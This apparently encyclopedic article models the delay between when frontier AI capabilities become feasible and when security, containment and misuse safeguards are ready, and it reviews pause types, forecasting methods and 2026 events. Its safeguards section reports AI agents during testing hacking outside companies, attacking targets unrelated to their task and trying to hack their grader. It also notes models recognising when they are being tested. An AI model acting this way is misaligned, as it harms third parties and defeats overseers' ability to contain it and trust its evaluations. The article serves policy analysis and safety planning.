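# The gap between when frontier AI can be built and when it can be safely released: modelling the delay and deciding whether to pause

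## What has to be ready before a frontier model is trained, used and released

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, chief executive Dario Amodei wanted the time mainly to secure the model against theft and to improve its alignment, roughly how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He wrote that no security incident had forced the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

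A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability anyone has reached so far. The work needed to make such a model safe to train, use and sell may not be finished by the time developers can build it. For any given capability, the feasibility date is when developers could reach it if they went as fast as the technology allows, and the readiness date is when the security, testing and safeguards for it are in place. If the readiness date comes later, a developer or a government has to choose between waiting and going ahead without those protections.

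Protections have to be ready at different times, because some dangers begin before release. Someone can steal a model while it is still being trained, and a model can take unauthorized actions while its developer is testing it. Misuse by customers becomes a risk only when they get access to the model.

### From pretraining to release

Development begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. What it learns is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights gets a working model without paying for the training run, and without the screening that the developer places around its own copy. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, so a developer needs its security in place before the weights become worth stealing, in practice by the time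 a large run is under way. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic counts well-resourced states among the likely attackers and asks developers to guard the whole development environment against insiders as well as outsiders. Some alignment work also belongs at this stage. Anthropic was reviewing its training data for alignment, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

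A freshly pretrained model continues text and does little else reliably. Developers make it useful in post-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to techniques used at that stage. For models meant to act on their own, much of this work is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants, so a model can learn to score well in ways nobody intended, and it can do so while it has access to tools and a computer.

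Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, gives "alignment" two senses: how well a model follows a user's instructions and intentions, and how well it keeps to human values and ethics. The two can conflict, as when a user wants help with an attack. Alignment also differs from capability, since a model can become much more capable without becoming any more aligned.

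No training method yet guarantees alignment, so developers also contain models (with closed-off computing environments, limited network access and narrow permissions) and monitor what they do. Both safeguards failed repeatedly in 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that a misconfigured test let Meta's Muse model onto the internet, where it hacked another company. Google's Gemini got into three companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations.

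All of these break-ins happened during tests, not customer use. A company that treats launch as the deadline for its safety work would have had nothing ready for them. OpenAI drew much the same conclusion in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it described monitoring, alignment and containment as newly urgent at every stage of training.

The tests are mostly capability evaluations, which measure what a model is able to do, even if it doesn't usually do it. For example, they test whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw, or bring a novice closer to a biological weapon. Companies typically run evaluations during training and both before and after deployment, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. Evaluations don't protect anyone by themselves, but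 developers use them to determine which protections are needed.

A model that completes a dangerous task in testing is clearly capable of it, but a model that fails may be capable too. The testers may have prompted it badly or given it too little time, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, which has made reliable testing before deployment harder. In 2025, several companies' tests could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, so the companies released the models with additional safeguards. In effect, the safeguards were needed as soon as the companies could no longer rule out the danger, before anyone could show that it existed.

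The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff start to use the model, including for AI research, whether or not the public has it. Employees tend to give a model more access than customers can, for example to the company's code and computing clusters, so an unauthorized action can affect more systems. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a relatively mild case at OpenAI, involving a model that the company had trained to work on long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions, and limited use by staff revealed kinds of failure that the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI suspended access and restored it, in limited form, only after writing new evaluations, improving the model's alignment over long tasks and adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions, since a single step might look harmless.

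Internal use also carries a risk that release does not. A model that helps with AI research helps to build its successor, and if each generation speeds up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, capability may grow faster than researchers' understanding of it. One protection is a fixed waiting period after training during which nobody may use the new model to make later models more capable. Another is a formal risk assessment each time a company begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes and supports Amodei's call for the law to require these assessments. Existing documents cover internal use less consistently. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that the company has deployed externally and only in some cases to internal use.

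General release gives everyone access to the model, including people who want to break into a bank or make a pathogen. The protections at this stage are what the industry usually calls safeguards, though the term properly covers any measure that prevents misuse of a model or unauthorized action by it. They include misuse classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), account monitoring, and limits on who gets the strongest capabilities. Each of these lets something through, so developers combine them in layers during training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, a strategy that the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. If the layers fail, a company that serves the model from its own computers can still withdraw it, but it cannot withdraw stolen weights.

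Companies use safety frameworks to set out which protections each capability requires, typically by naming a threshold and the measures that must accompany it. METR describes these frameworks as protocols for keeping the risks of developing and deploying the most advanced models at an acceptable level. It introduced the idea in 2023 and has since counted twelve examples. In August 2026, OpenAI saw early evidence that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own framework, which directly affected how it could continue developing the model.

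A framework lets a company check its readiness against a list, but the company usually wrote that list and can rewrite it. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its framework that same month. Anthropic's delay also began with a change of standard. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company had decided that the next generation of models called for better alignment and security than it then had. So a readiness date can move by months because someone has changed the standard, even if the pace of work stays the same.

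### What "as fast as technically feasible" means

The feasibility date needs the same care, because it is easy to mistake for a prediction. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes dated forecasts of AI milestones, clarified that its forecasts are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Its supporting documents had implied some allowance for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. The group chose to forecast the case without such slowdowns because it thought this was more informative than guessing how likely each degree of slowdown was.

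The group's model of when frontier AI becomes feasible still includes delays that no decision can remove, because computing power can grow only so fast and a better algorithm improves an AI model only after a training run uses it. The forecasts leave out any choice to wait, whether a company makes it or a government imposes it.

The group's Automated Coder milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. A forecast of its date estimates how soon such a system could exist inside a company, not when it would arrive after deliberate delays or when the public would get it. If developers stop for a year to fix their security and the milestone arrives a year after the forecast date, the forecast may still have been right. But before anyone can grade a forecast when the milestone comes late, somebody has to work out how much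 of the lateness was chosen and how much was due to technical difficulty, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

### Four kinds of stop

When protection is late, a developer can stop at several points, and what carries on differs a good deal from one to the next.

- A release hold keeps a finished model from the public, while development may continue. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reported.
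- A limit on internal use restricts what the developer's own staff may do with a model. OpenAI's suspension of access to its long-running model is an example.
- A training pause by one developer stops or postpones the runs that would produce something more capable. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek.
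- An industry-wide pause would stop such training at every frontier developer at once, through agreement or law. It remains a proposal, most famously that of the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 2023, which asked all laboratories for a halt of at least six months.

A release hold addresses misuse by the public, but not theft of the model or its misbehaviour in the laboratory. It also leaves the developer free to use the model to build the next one. Much research can also continue during a training pause. Business Today reported that Anthropic's smaller-scale research and development would continue during its six-week pause. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated that this pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought his model somewhat underestimated the effect. Even if that figure is imprecise, it is reasonable to think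 that a developer who continues research during a pause can recover much of the lost progress once the training run starts.

News reports use "pause" for nearly all of this. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay behind the November announcement, covered a late start to pretraining, a hold on the general release of some new models until Anthropic's misuse classifiers improved, and a restriction on employees' use of one model. Amodei wrote that the company had "paused" the releases and "delayed" the pretraining. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These statements are consistent because he was rejecting a halt to development and had not announced one, but a reader of the headlines could easily see a contradiction.

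Press coverage confused the measures further. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied the six-week delay to a model's public release, when it was the pretraining of the next model that was delayed. Nolan's headline describes a pause on release, but her text describes a delay to training. The Associated Press story, which ran as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, correctly identified the stage. A model that starts training late will probably be released late, so "delayed release" is not false. But the phrase leaves unclear whether something dangerous already exists inside the company during the delay, as may well be the case when a release is held.

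The companies prefer the word "pacing", but its meaning is not much more consistent. Amodei uses it to mean giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, and he says explicitly that it does not mean halting training. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* likewise insists that the point "is not to stop progress". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more strictly, as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction, which can be one country or many. A single company that slows down while its rivals carry on may fully meet Amodei's definition but barely count as pacing under the stricter one.

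## A model of the gap between the two dates

A developer can work out whether it has to wait, and for how long, by comparing the feasibility date with the readiness date. This comparison can be written as a small model. The model here is this reference's own synthesis, although an economist and a philosopher, among others, published models in 2026 that share several of its parts.

Let k stand for a level of capability, C(k) for its feasibility date and S(k) for its readiness date. The readiness gap is

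G(k) = S(k) − C(k).

If developers could reach level k in March 2028 but will not have the protections for it until September 2029, the gap is 18 months. If they have the protections by December 2027, the gap is minus three months. A negative gap doesn't bring anything forward, because nobody can release a model that nobody can build yet. So the delay is

delay(k) = max(0, G(k)),

which means the gap if it is positive and zero otherwise. The earliest safe release is the later of C(k) and S(k), or equivalently C(k) plus the delay. "Safe" has a narrow meaning here: the developer has whatever protections someone has specified for level k.

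C(k) assumes development at full speed, but S(k) has no comparable natural benchmark because it depends on how much safety work a company decides to do. A company can usually bring S(k) forward by moving staff and computing power into safety work, though this slows development somewhat.

### Separate dates for training, internal use and release

A developer needs secure weights before it needs misuse classifiers, so one readiness date per level is too few. The model needs three, and they form a chain:

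- Training starts when the developer could begin the run or when its security is ready, whichever is later.
- Internal use starts at the end of training or when containment and monitoring are ready, whichever is later.
- Release comes at the start of internal use or when the misuse safeguards are ready, whichever is later.

Suppose a six-month run could start in January 2028, but the security for it is ready only in April. Training then ends in October instead of July. If monitoring has been ready since August, staff can start using the model at once. If the misuse classifiers take until December, the public gets the model in December, five months later than at full speed. It would be natural to blame three of those months on security. But the classifiers would have held the release until December even if training had started on time. (This assumes the company can build the classifiers without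 the finished model, which is doubtful.)

When only the release safeguards are late, development can continue, so the developer's private models pull ahead of its public ones. The best models have recently gained about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. If a company keeps developing at that pace but holds every new model for a year, its best private model will be about 15 points ahead of its best public one. If AI research speeds up, the gap will grow even if the hold stays at one year, and if the pace doubles, the gap will reach about 30 points.

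If the protections for training are late, the developer has to stop the training run. If those for internal use are late, it may have a finished model that its researchers cannot use to build the next one. In both cases development stops, at least in part, which delays later models too.

A pause doesn't necessarily delay capabilities by its own length. Lifland put the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay at a few days. He projected that the 60-to-90-day waiting period Amodei proposed would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five. These are medians of wide distributions, and he assumed that the rule would begin in January 2027 and apply to every incremental improvement. A short wait can therefore delay capabilities by more than its own length if it recurs with each generation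 of models, while a longer one may delay them very little if research continues in the meantime. A one-year readiness gap in training security would stop training for a year, but estimating the resulting delay in capabilities requires a further model of how AI research proceeds.

The order of the chain can also change, so that the readiness date for internal AI research comes after the date for release. The AI Futures Project has proposed letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. Companies would then probably release models before their own researchers could use them for AI research, which the group calls a "negative internal-public gap". This gap would give the public more time to respond to a new model before it helped to build a stronger one.

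Anthropic's measures of November 2026 involved all three dates. The company started pretraining late, held releases, and adopted a 14-day wait before using newly trained models for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It used the extra weeks before pretraining to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to set up computing systems that protect the weights better. Those systems mainly affect the first of the three dates, so the company could finish them on schedule and still have no classifiers good enough for a release.

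### When capability outruns readiness

Amodei wrote in his September essay that capability should advance slowly enough that risk prevention "has time to keep up". To derive dates from this, we can measure readiness on the same scale as capability, so that a readiness of 30 means protections are good enough for any model up to 30 points above the starting level.

Suppose capability grows by 15 points a year and readiness by 10, from a common start. A level 30 points up is feasible in year 2 and ready in year 3, a gap of one year. A level 60 points up is feasible in year 4 and ready in year 6. In general,

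G(k) = k/10 − k/15 = k/30 years,

so each further year of capability growth, worth 15 points, adds six months to the gap.

A one-year pause at level 30 would close the gap if safety work continued at its old rate during the pause (how much that work would achieve is a separate question). But if both rates then resumed, after two more years of development the gap would again be one year. To keep it closed, developers would have to slow capability growth to 10 points a year or speed up safety work to 15.

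A head start in readiness can hide the problem for a while. If readiness begins 10 points ahead of capability, the delay starts in year 2, when capability catches up at level 30. Until then every model comes out on time, and a company might well conclude that its safety work is fast enough. By year 4 the delay is one year.

Assuming constant rates may also be too optimistic. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between two of the AI Futures Project's milestones: the Automated Coder and an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this period lasts 18 months. Because computing power grows and each better model speeds up research on its successor, research ends up 28 times as fast as it began, and developers cover the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. Safety knowledge accumulates at a steady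 rate if the company's allocation of resources stays the same. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also combines exponentially growing research speed with safety knowledge that grows in proportion to time. Under these assumptions, most of the gap opens near the end. Both papers present their figures as an illustrative scenario, not an estimate, but if AI does accelerate its own development, a trend fitted to the early months would badly understate the later gap.

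This model places readiness on a capability scale, which is only roughly accurate. An index combines many abilities into one number, but safeguards address particular abilities. Two AI models with the same score may differ greatly in how much they could help someone plan a cyberattack or make a pathogen. The AI Futures Project suggests an index that focuses on risky capabilities such as automating AI research. That would help, but a developer could still be ready to handle an AI model's biology capabilities but not its hacking capabilities.

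Security fits the scale worst. How secure a company is depends on who is trying to steal from it, and attackers improve too, partly by using AI. A data centre that was secure enough for a given model in 2027 may not be secure enough for the same model in 2029, so readiness can fall even if the company changes nothing. Some dangers also don't come from a particular model. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that thieves could steal a company's algorithmic discoveries and use them to cause harm even if the company never built a dangerous model.

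### What uncertainty does to the expected delay

Nobody knows either date in advance, and this uncertainty increases the expected delay. As an invented example, suppose both dates are normally distributed. C(k) has a mean of 2028.4 (late May 2028) and a standard deviation of 1.2 years, and S(k) has a mean of 2029.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. The mean gap is then 0.6 years, or about seven months.

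If the dates are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of √(1.2² + 1.5²) = 1.92 years. The chance that it exceeds one year is about 42%. The expected delay follows from a standard formula for a normal variable cut off at zero,

E[delay] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gap, and Φ and φ are the cumulative probability and the density of the standard normal distribution. With μ = 0.6 and σ = 1.92 it comes to 1.1 years, nearly twice the mean gap.

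The expected delay is longer than the mean gap because safety work finishes first in about 38% of cases. Those cases count as negative numbers in the mean gap but as zero in the delay. Averaged over all outcomes, this makes the expected delay 0.5 years longer than the mean gap. Even if the two dates had the same mean, the expected delay would be about nine months. Someone who takes a best guess for each date and subtracts will plan for too short a delay.

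The two dates may well be correlated. If AI tools speed up all technical work, capability and safeguards both arrive early, and the correlation is positive. If a breakthrough produces a kind of model that existing safeguards do not fit, C(k) comes early and S(k) comes late, and the correlation is negative.

| Correlation between the dates | Chance of any delay | Chance of a delay over one year | Expected delay |
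|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 60% | 43% | 1.3 years |
| 0 | 62% | 42% | 1.1 years |
| 0.5 | 67% | 39% | 0.9 years |

Positive correlation makes some delay slightly more likely, because safety work is behind on average and the two dates now move together. But it also makes very long delays rarer, so the expected delay falls. With these inputs, the chance of a gap over one year barely changes with the correlation and stays near 40%, so a planner who cares mainly about that threshold doesn't need to know precisely how the dates depend on each other.

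### Where a single readiness date breaks down

A safety programme is ready only when its last necessary part is ready, which makes the date later than most people would guess. Suppose a model needs three safeguards, each with an even chance of being ready by the start of 2029. If their dates are independent, the chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight. If each date has a standard deviation of 1.5 years, the expected date for the full set is about 2030.3, well over a year later than for any one safeguard. This calculation is too pessimistic when one safeguard can stand in for another, as when tight access limits make up for a weak classifier. But not all safeguards are interchangeable, and good monitoring can't make up for a company's failure to protect its model's weights.

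Safety work may also need the model it is meant to make safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that researchers make only moderate progress while they work on precursors, then rapid progress once they can study the real system. His timeline has a very productive period of weeks to months, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. These durations are assumptions, but the basic idea is plausible because researchers can't fully test a model before it exists.

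If the last stage of the work takes w months and can start only when the model is finished, then S(k) can be no earlier than C(k) + w. The gap is therefore at least w months, even if everything else is on time. But it may be shorter than the earlier rates imply. In the example with rates of 15 and 10, readiness is at 20 when level 30 becomes feasible. If access to the new model doubles the pace of safety work, the remaining 10 points take six months instead of a year. Halting training would then also delay part of the safety work, because researchers would be waiting for the model they needed to study.

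Test results also make the date harder to predict. In one version of Bostrom's model, researchers don't know how dangerous a finished system is, and run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system fails with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe, so one with a 20% chance of catastrophe passes four times out of five, and a single pass is weak evidence of safety. The best plan is then a rule for launching or waiting based on the results so far, which doesn't give a fixed date in advance. S(k) can still be a random date whose distribution changes with each test, which is a reason to treat the probabilities in the table above as a forecast to revise.

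The model also treats readiness as all or nothing, although protection comes in degrees. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" but never precisely zero. To put a date on readiness, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the date is quite sensitive to that choice.

Gan's paper measures danger as a hazard rate, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control given that none has happened yet. The rate can exceed one a month, which means that the expected wait is under a month. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that scales the hazard down. Without that knowledge, the last model in Gan's scenario would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in operation. The scenario's ceiling is 0.0492 a month, about 57 times lower, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. If the company puts all of its computing power into safety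 research, each halving takes 2.9 months and reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months.

That is slightly less than the 18 months needed to build the model at full speed, but a company that used all its computing power for safety would never build the model. With the 5% of computing power that Gan assumes companies normally give to safety, halving the hazard takes about eight months and all the safety work takes about 47, which would leave a readiness gap of nearly two and a half years. Each time a regulator halves the permitted hazard, the readiness date moves 2.9 to 8 months later, depending on the share of computing power given to safety.

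There is no agreement on either the ceiling or the starting hazard. The AI Futures Project gave 1% existential risk per company per month as an example of a ceiling, and called it enormously high compared with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. For the starting hazard, Gan takes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from the same group, and notes that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%, though these don't measure quite the same thing. Keeping Gan's ceiling and research productivity but lowering the risk at full speed to 5% reduces the minimum from 17.2 months to about three. Gan's own results don't change at lower risks, because the paper lowers the ceiling in proportion. Two people who agree on the pace of safety research could therefore still put the readiness date more than a year apart.

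The safe release date may not exist. Westover argues that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he reads Amodei as more hopeful about what a slowdown in one country could achieve. If there is any chance that the protections for level k never arrive, the expected delay is infinite and therefore not useful. One can still ask how likely the gap is to exceed one year, or five, and these are better questions for experts anyway.

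Westover also worries that a developer that waits until C(k) to check whether S(k) has passed may take longer to stop than it expects. The formula max(0, G) assumes that development stops exactly where it should. If testers detect level k late, or a training run overshoots it, the developer needs a margin, which means stopping at some level below k.

### How published models decide the length of the wait

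Gan's model is the closest published model to this one. It has a full-speed date for every capability level and measures delay as how many months after that date the level arrives. Unlike this model, it caps the delay at 12 months, which represents the time a rival would need to catch up. The cap applies at every level, because a company that fell 13 months behind at an early level and then recovered could already have lost its lead.

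If a regulator sets both a ceiling on danger and a cap on delay, the gap can be too long for any policy to satisfy both. In Gan's scenario the developer has at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 the cap allows. If safety research is less than about 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months spent only on safety research would not be enough. The regulator then has to accept more danger or give up the lead. The simple gap model can produce a delay of any length, so it needs this kind of outside limit before anyone uses it to decide on a pause.

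Gan also separates the danger of operating an AI system, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which grows with each gain in capability. A pause stops only the second danger. This distinction corresponds fairly well to separate readiness dates for internal use and training. But the catastrophe in Gan's model is loss of control, so the model omits the misuse safeguards that a public release requires. It also cannot represent a company that withholds one system from release while its private systems continue to advance.

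Bostrom defines the launch date in almost the same way, as the time until the technology is available plus a deliberate pause, but his model has no required standard. The decision-maker waits as long as the safety gained from more waiting outweighs the losses, which include deaths from causes that advanced AI might have prevented, and then launches with whatever risk remains. Slower safety work always means a longer delay in the gap model, whereas in Bostrom's the longest delays come at intermediate speeds, because there is little point in waiting for safety work that achieves very little. The exception is when the initial risk is very high and hardly falls, in which case the best choice in the model is never to launch. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people now alive, and someone who gave weight to future generations would accept far longer delays for the same reduction in risk.

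*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a rival directly, with a follower that starts six months behind and closes the gap while the leader pauses. The longest the leader can pause before the follower overtakes is 12.0 months if the full-speed period lasts 18 months, and 11.9 if it lasts 36. These figures give little independent support to the 12-month cap in Gan's paper, because they largely follow from the 12-month catch-up time that the model takes as one of its targets.

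The same caution applies to the other figures. Gan's 12-month cap, 18-month period and 75% risk all come from one worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the ceiling so that meeting it would take exactly a year at the assumed productivity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* fits its model to the same group's judgment that a good regulatory regime could reduce the risk to 40%. The papers are useful for working out what these judgments imply together, but they are not independent evidence that a readiness gap would last about a year or that a leading developer could wait that long.

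## Forecasting when a capability becomes technically feasible

Forecasters predict when a capability will become feasible by taking something they can measure today, estimating how fast it is growing, and deciding what value it will have when developers reach that capability. The last step usually has the least evidence behind it. The AI Futures Project documents all three steps for its Automated Coder milestone. Its forecasts assume development at full speed, so their dates can be used directly as C.

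The group's AI Futures Model simulates AI research. It centres on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better software. If new algorithms get the same capability from a tenth of the computing power, effective compute rises tenfold. The model projects the growth of computing power and research staff, converts effective compute into a capability level, and estimates how much of the coding work AI can do at that level. As AI does more of the coding, research speeds up and the next level comes sooner. The forecasters run the model many times with different plausible inputs to get a probability distribution of dates, which each of them then adjusts by hand for what the model leaves out.

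The model still needs, as an input, the capability level that counts as an Automated Coder. By August 2026 the group could set this level using any of three "anchors": time horizons, coding uplift and revenue.

### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating AI models by the length of the tasks they can finish. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR describes how it estimates this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model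 can work unattended. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire unfamiliar with the project could do in two hours.

The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. As models improved, METR began to run out of hard enough tasks. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When a model solves almost every task, the 50% point depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve.

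On 20 November 2026, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is slightly slower than the 89-day doubling time METR estimated in January for the period since 2024, though the tasks differ. The new suite also tests judgment, on which models did worse. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

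The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if the doubling time is reliable, progress may not be steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

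Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon on software tasks that are easy to check at around 20 times METR's figure; its author had expected a factor of four. On typical tasks inside AI companies, the same post puts the horizon at a half to a third of METR's figure. More recent data suggest a larger shortfall. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, compared with METR's figure of a working week.

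Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's trend badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the discrepancy is growing. He is probably right that the discrepancy is large. Whether it is growing is harder to judge, because OpenAI's staff may have given their agents harder work as the models improved.

Predicting a date for the Automated Coder from time horizons requires an assumption about how long a horizon it needs. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that this is unclear, and that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered the required horizon, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. At the update's doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by six or seven months.

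### Coding uplift

The group now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If U is today's uplift, U* the uplift at the milestone and d the doubling time, the wait is

d × log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1)).

In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, gave median estimates of 2x for today's uplift, five months for the doubling time and 20x for the milestone. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone at about May 2028.

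None of the three inputs is well established. For today's uplift, Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. That figure comes from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thought this range was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave a much higher average of 4x.

The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. But the second survey covered Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The surveys also aren't strictly comparable, since the first figure is a median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference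 to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

The table shows the dates the formula gives from August 2026, with the milestone fixed at 20x.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | September 2027 | May 2027 |
| 2x | May 2028 | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 1.04x | April 2030 | March 2029 |

These dates span almost three years. The whole wait is proportional to the doubling time, whereas halving today's value of uplift minus one adds only one more doubling. The choice of milestone matters even less, since using 32x, the median in the full model, would add under four months to Kokotajlo's date. The full model also lets growth accelerate as AI takes over more of the coding, so the simple version may underestimate growth near the end.

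### Revenue and the check against AI 2027

The third anchor is the annual revenue of the leading AI developer. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group extrapolates this relationship and guesses what revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company gives to customers instead of research. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow, so their median estimate for current growth was five- to sevenfold a year.

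All three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three and used them in the same simulation. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift inputs.

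As a separate check, the group compared events with *AI 2027*, the detailed scenario it published in 2025. In August it judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

The overall grade combines metrics that vary widely. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts about an earlier grade of 65%, a critic pointed out that uplift was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction kept the total up. The reply was that revenue, then at 80%, had since exceeded the prediction. The uplift score was low partly because the group had lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's start. The 17% is therefore a poor measure of how fast uplift was growing, but the revision also shows how little anyone knew about uplift in 2025.

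### The revision of November 2026

Three months later the forecasts changed abruptly. On 5 November METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, with access to unreleased models and internal data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that growth on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index was 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

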